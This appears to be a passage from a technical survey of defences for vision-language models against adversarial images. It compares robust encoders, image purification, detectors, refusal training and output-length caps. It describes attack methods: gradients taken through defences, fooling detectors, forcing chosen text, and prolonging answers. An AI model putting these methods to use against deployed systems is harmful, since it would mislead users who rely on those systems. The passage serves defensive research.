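Here φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the copy being trained. For each image, training uses ten steps of PGD to search for the perturbation that moves φ's encoding furthest from φ₀'s encoding of the clean image, then adjusts φ to shrink that distance. The allowed perturbations include zero, so the objective also keeps φ's encodings of clean images close to the originals. The resulting encoder, FARE, can therefore replace CLIP inside LLaVA without retraining the connector or decoder. Training FARE took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

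With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 under attacks of that size rose from zero to 30.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.3%. Clean accuracy fell further on TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in photographs, from 37.1% to 27.6%. Training at 2/255 kept clean accuracy on VQAv2 higher, at 71.7%, but accuracy under the 4/255 attack was only 23.0%.

Refinements of this method have brought small gains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, also trained the encoder to match each attacked image with its written caption. Across four question-answering benchmarks, their model averaged 24.5% accuracy under attack at 4/255 and 47.5% on clean images, compared with 23.6% and 48.1% for FARE. Differences this small might disappear if the models were retrained.

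Much larger gains came from using perturbed images from the start of training. *Double Visual Defense* describes a CLIP-style encoder trained on perturbed images throughout its pre-training, which covered more than 5 billion samples. The researchers also perturbed the images when they trained Delta2-LLaVA to follow instructions. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy with each kind of training.

| Training | VQAv2: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | TextVQA: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
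|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% | 26.2% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Robust pre-training | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| Delta2-LLaVA (tuned at 8/255) | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% | 38.2% | 32.4% | 22.5% |

The last two models use a larger encoder than the first two, which probably explains some of their clean accuracy. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares encoders of the same size and image resolution. Its best encoder of that size, also pre-trained on attacked images from the web, gave a caption score of 120.3 on clean COCO images and 81.0 at 8/255, compared with 108.7 and 48.6 for FARE. A stronger attack with the same budget, which used several reference captions and retried the images where earlier attempts had failed,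 cut the two attacked scores to 53.1 and 17.9. Robustness figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even at the same ε.

Malik and colleagues also found that the encoder has to be robust first. When they trained LLaVA on attacked images with an ordinary CLIP encoder, average question-answering accuracy on clean images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the stronger attack stayed at zero. With a robust encoder, the same training raised accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.5 points.

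FARE restored a good part of LLaVA's accuracy by changing only the encoder. This counts against the conclusion Arokiaraj and colleagues drew from the coconut experiment, that hardening the encoder is probably not enough because the decoder determines the outcome.

A robust encoder also makes it harder to force a model to write chosen text, since such attacks reach the decoder through the encoder. With perturbations of up to 16/255, attackers made LLaVA write a chosen string in all 60 test cases with ordinary CLIP, in 65.0% with FARE and in 3.3% with Delta2-LLaVA. The rate for TeCoA, an older robust encoder, was 26.7%, but when the attack failed, its captions fitted the pictures worse than FARE's did. A low success rate can mean that the model makes little use of the image. These tests used fixed target sentences, so they don't show how well robust encoders resist attacks on answer length.

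### Cleaning the image first

Someone who uses a finished model can't retrain its encoder but can process the image before the model receives it. Resizing and compression discard fine detail, and some of the perturbation with it. JPEG, for instance, describes each small block of the image as a mix of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the amounts, so a small enough change can disappear in the rounding. Diffusion purification first mixes the image with random noise,

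xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise. A smaller α hides more of the perturbation, but also more of the picture's own detail, which the generator then has to guess.

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffCAP, which adjusts the amount of noise to each image. It adds noise in small steps until two successive encodings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Under attack at 4/255, DiffCAP raised LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 from zero to 68.5%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4 points. On TextVQA, it raised attacked accuracy from zero to 28.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 37.1% to 28.3%.

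Purification damages small text most because purifiers often shrink the image first. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, using an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The Divide-and-Conquer purifier normally resizes its input to 256 × 256 pixels, which lowered clean accuracy on TextVQA by 35.7 points. When the researchers instead purified overlapping tiles of the full-size image, accuracy fell by 4.0 points, or 5.9 on a larger held-out set.

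Keeping the drop that small also required a majority vote over 20 purified copies of each image. Averaging the scores of four copies led to a drop of 10.8 points. Each copy took 1.41 seconds, so 20 copies of one image would take about 28 seconds if processed one after another.

On simulated shopping pages, purifying only the product photos reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page. The agent chooses by looking at those photos, so an attacker perturbs the same pixels that the purifier has to leave intact.

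### Attackers who know the defence

A test with ready-made perturbations shows only how a defence performs against someone who doesn't know about it. An attacker who does know can optimise through it. If D is the defence and r its random noise, the attacker replaces the loss L(x + δ) with

average over r of L( D(x + δ, r) )

and averages the gradient over several draws of the noise. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation when working backwards from the loss to the pixels.

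Lin and colleagues ran both tests on the shopping pages, which showed five products each. The attacker tried to make the agent choose one wrong product by changing its photo by up to 64/255, which was visible but left the product recognisable. The table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked pages, or 20 for DiffCAP.

| Defence | Loss on clean pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker aware |
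|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 point | 25.0% | 10.0% |

JPEG compression and random noise lost most of their effectiveness once the attacker knew about them. The diffusion purifiers kept more of theirs, but Lin and colleagues treat the figures in the last column as upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that broke diffusion defences for images by computing gradients through the whole denoising process.

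DiffCAP's result looks very different from the one its designers reported. In their test with an informed attacker and a budget of 8/255, LLaVA with DiffCAP scored 66.9% on VQAv2, compared with 69.9% on clean images. The much larger budget on the shopping pages explains some of the gap. Lin and colleagues also found DiffCAP useful at 8/255, where it raised accuracy on attacked TextVQA images from 22.8% to 60.6%. But the designers' informed attack may have been weak, since it reduced accuracy only slightly more than their ordinary attack, which left it at 67.5%.

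Another likely reason is that DiffCAP uses the attacked image to decide how much noise to add. SSNI, another purifier that estimates the noise level from the image, kept 56.7% accuracy on the shopping pages, while a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean images by the same amount kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly rose when the attacker added a smooth, low-frequency perturbation, which resembles ordinary image content.

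Attackers don't need to know the exact defence. On TextVQA, JPEG compression at quality 20 gave 70.6% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 that were optimised to survive qualities of 60 to 95. Adding a perturbation optimised over qualities of 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 58.5%. Malik and colleagues found a similar limit with random noise. The noise helped ordinary LLaVA even when the attacker averaged over many draws, but not when the attacker had full white-box access to the defended system.

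### Detection after the connector

A detector could flag an altered image without changing it. Arokiaraj and colleagues propose placing one between the connector and the decoder but did not build it. Their evidence is the classifier that separated susceptible from resistant images with an AUC of 0.858, though its labels were partly circular.

The comparison also included only attacked images, so it does not show whether the classifier can tell attacked images from clean ones, as a detector must. The classifier still scored 0.630 on the clean versions of the same photographs, which suggests that some of the signal came from the subject of the picture.

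A detector trained only on clean images avoids the circular labels. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes one that learns how clean images compare with a set of text prompts and looks for departures from that pattern. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also compares an image's responses with those of clean images. Both use a model's shared space for images and text, so they don't test whether detection would work better on the tokens after the connector.

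A detector for adversarial images needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of ordinary images, only about one alarm in 110 will be real. An attacker who knows how the detector works can add its score to the loss and look for a perturbation that fools both the detector and the model.

### Why refusals don't correct perception

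Refusal training teaches a model which requests to decline, based on how it interprets the request and the image. When ChatGPT mistook the acne drug Roaccutane for a pregnancy supplement, this training offered no protection, because the question would have been harmless if asked about a supplement. Jain and colleagues point out more generally that weaknesses inherited from a vision encoder persist even when the language model is well aligned.

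A refusal can also hide a false perception, as it did with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They usually declined to identify people but named the wrong man in one perturbed news screenshot. Refusing every medical question about a photograph would have prevented the dangerous advice about Roaccutane, but also all the correct advice about other medicines.

### False labels and distractors

A robust encoder doesn't remove a legible false label either. If a photograph shows a clock beside a note reading "taxi", FARE's objective counts the note as part of the clean image and trains the encoder to preserve that image's original encoding. FARE may weaken such attacks by accident because it makes LLaVA worse at reading, but the model then also misses true text. A purifier that preserves small print will also leave a false label in place.

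Robust training may push pixel attacks towards legible text. Some images optimised against Delta2-LLaVA at 16/255 partly spelled out the attacker's sentence. *Double Visual Defense* suggests training on images with misleading text as a next step.

The closest equivalent of adversarial training for distractors is training on examples that include irrelevant content. Huynh and colleagues' fine-tuning on questions with irrelevant images more than halved the loss from five distractors. It is less clear whether this would help with a single misleading detail inside a diagram, since that detail can look like part of the problem.

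Such training could also teach a model to ignore useful context. Accurate preliminary notes helped considerably in the chest X-ray experiment by Lee and colleagues, and a model that learned to disregard all notes would lose that benefit. Training should include true and relevant additions as well as misleading ones, and tests should measure accuracy on both.

Asking the model to select its evidence first worked well in the multi-image experiments, provided the other images were then removed from the prompt. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recovered about 70% of the accuracy it had lost to five distractors. However, each question depended on a single image, and keeping only one image would remove necessary evidence from a question that compares two. The method also needs a model that selects well, which LLaVA-OneVision did not. Cropping to the relevant region might work similarly within a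 single image, but it can't help when a false label is on the object itself.

Neither method shows whether a claim is true. That requires a source the attacker can't alter. Asking the same model to describe the scene before it gives a verdict is not an independent check, because the false message in the surgical videos also affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's intermediate assessments.

Looking something up helps only if the search starts from uncorrupted information, such as a headline the model has read correctly. A reverse image search with the perturbed photograph may return the attacker's target. For a medicine, the printed name or barcode would probably be a safer search key than the picture, and for a patient, the hospital's record would probably be safer than a note on the scan. These checks take time, and some claims, such as whether a new mole is benign, can't be checked against any outside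 record.

### Limits on answer length

A cap on output tokens strictly limits how long an attack can make an answer. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that LingoLoop reaches the cap but doesn't bypass it. If normal answers average 67 tokens, as they did in one of LingoLoop's tests, a cap of 1,024 lets an attack make them about 15 times as long. A cap of 256 reduces that to about four times.

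The cost falls on legitimate long answers. If a model has a constant probability p of stopping at each token, the share of its answers that a cap of T tokens will cut off is

(1 − p)ᵀ

If an answer is equally likely to stop after each token, a cap of 256 tokens cuts off 0.6% of answers when they average 50 tokens and 60% when they average 500. Real stopping probabilities vary within a sentence, but the example shows why one cap can't suit both captions and detailed reports. A service could set different caps for different tasks. If a model reasons before answering, an attack that prolongs the reasoning could still use up the cap and leave the user with no answer. A cap on each answer also doesn't address attacks on the server's memory and scheduling, which *ChronoPatch* (2026) lists as a separate threat.

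The usual settings for discouraging repetitive loops did not stop LingoLoop. These settings push the model towards different words but don't make it more likely to stop. Fu and colleagues raised the penalty on words that had already appeared and, separately, banned the model from repeating any pair of tokens, but LingoLoop's outputs still reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. The ban also lengthened the outputs for Verbose Images from 328 tokens to 1,024 and made answers to clean images longer.

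Software that ends generation after many identical sequences would be a better form of loop detection. It should easily catch Hidden Tail's repeated control token if it monitors the raw tokens, because that token doesn't appear in the text shown to users. The threshold can't be too low, because a faithful transcription of a table may contain long runs of zeros. The software would also miss most outputs of the joint pixel-prompt attack, in which loops were very rare.

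The table lists the main evidence for each defence and the failures it leaves open.

| Defence | Stage protected | Main evidence | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust encoder | Perception, and output attacks through pixels | 52.4% on VQAv2 at 8/255, up from zero | Larger perturbations and false labels |
| JPEG or random noise | Perception | About 40% accuracy on attacked shopping pages | 8% to 12% against an informed attacker |
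| Diffusion purification | Perception | 51% to 81% against an informed attacker for the better methods | Stronger attacks, lost detail, delay |
| Detector after the connector | Perception | Proposal only | No test on attacked versus clean images |
| Refusal training | Output | Declines requests that look harmful | Honest answers about the wrong object |
| Training with distractors | Reasoning | Loss cut from 19.3 to 7.9 points | False claims, and possible neglect of useful context |
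| Selecting evidence | Reasoning | Accuracy up from 67.4% to 76.7% | Wrong selections and questions that need several images |
| Independent sources | Perception and reasoning | Individual cases | Searches that start from the altered image |
| Token cap | Output | Bounds the length of every answer | Cuts off long answers |
| Stopping at loops | Output | Should catch exact repetition | Long text that doesn't repeat |
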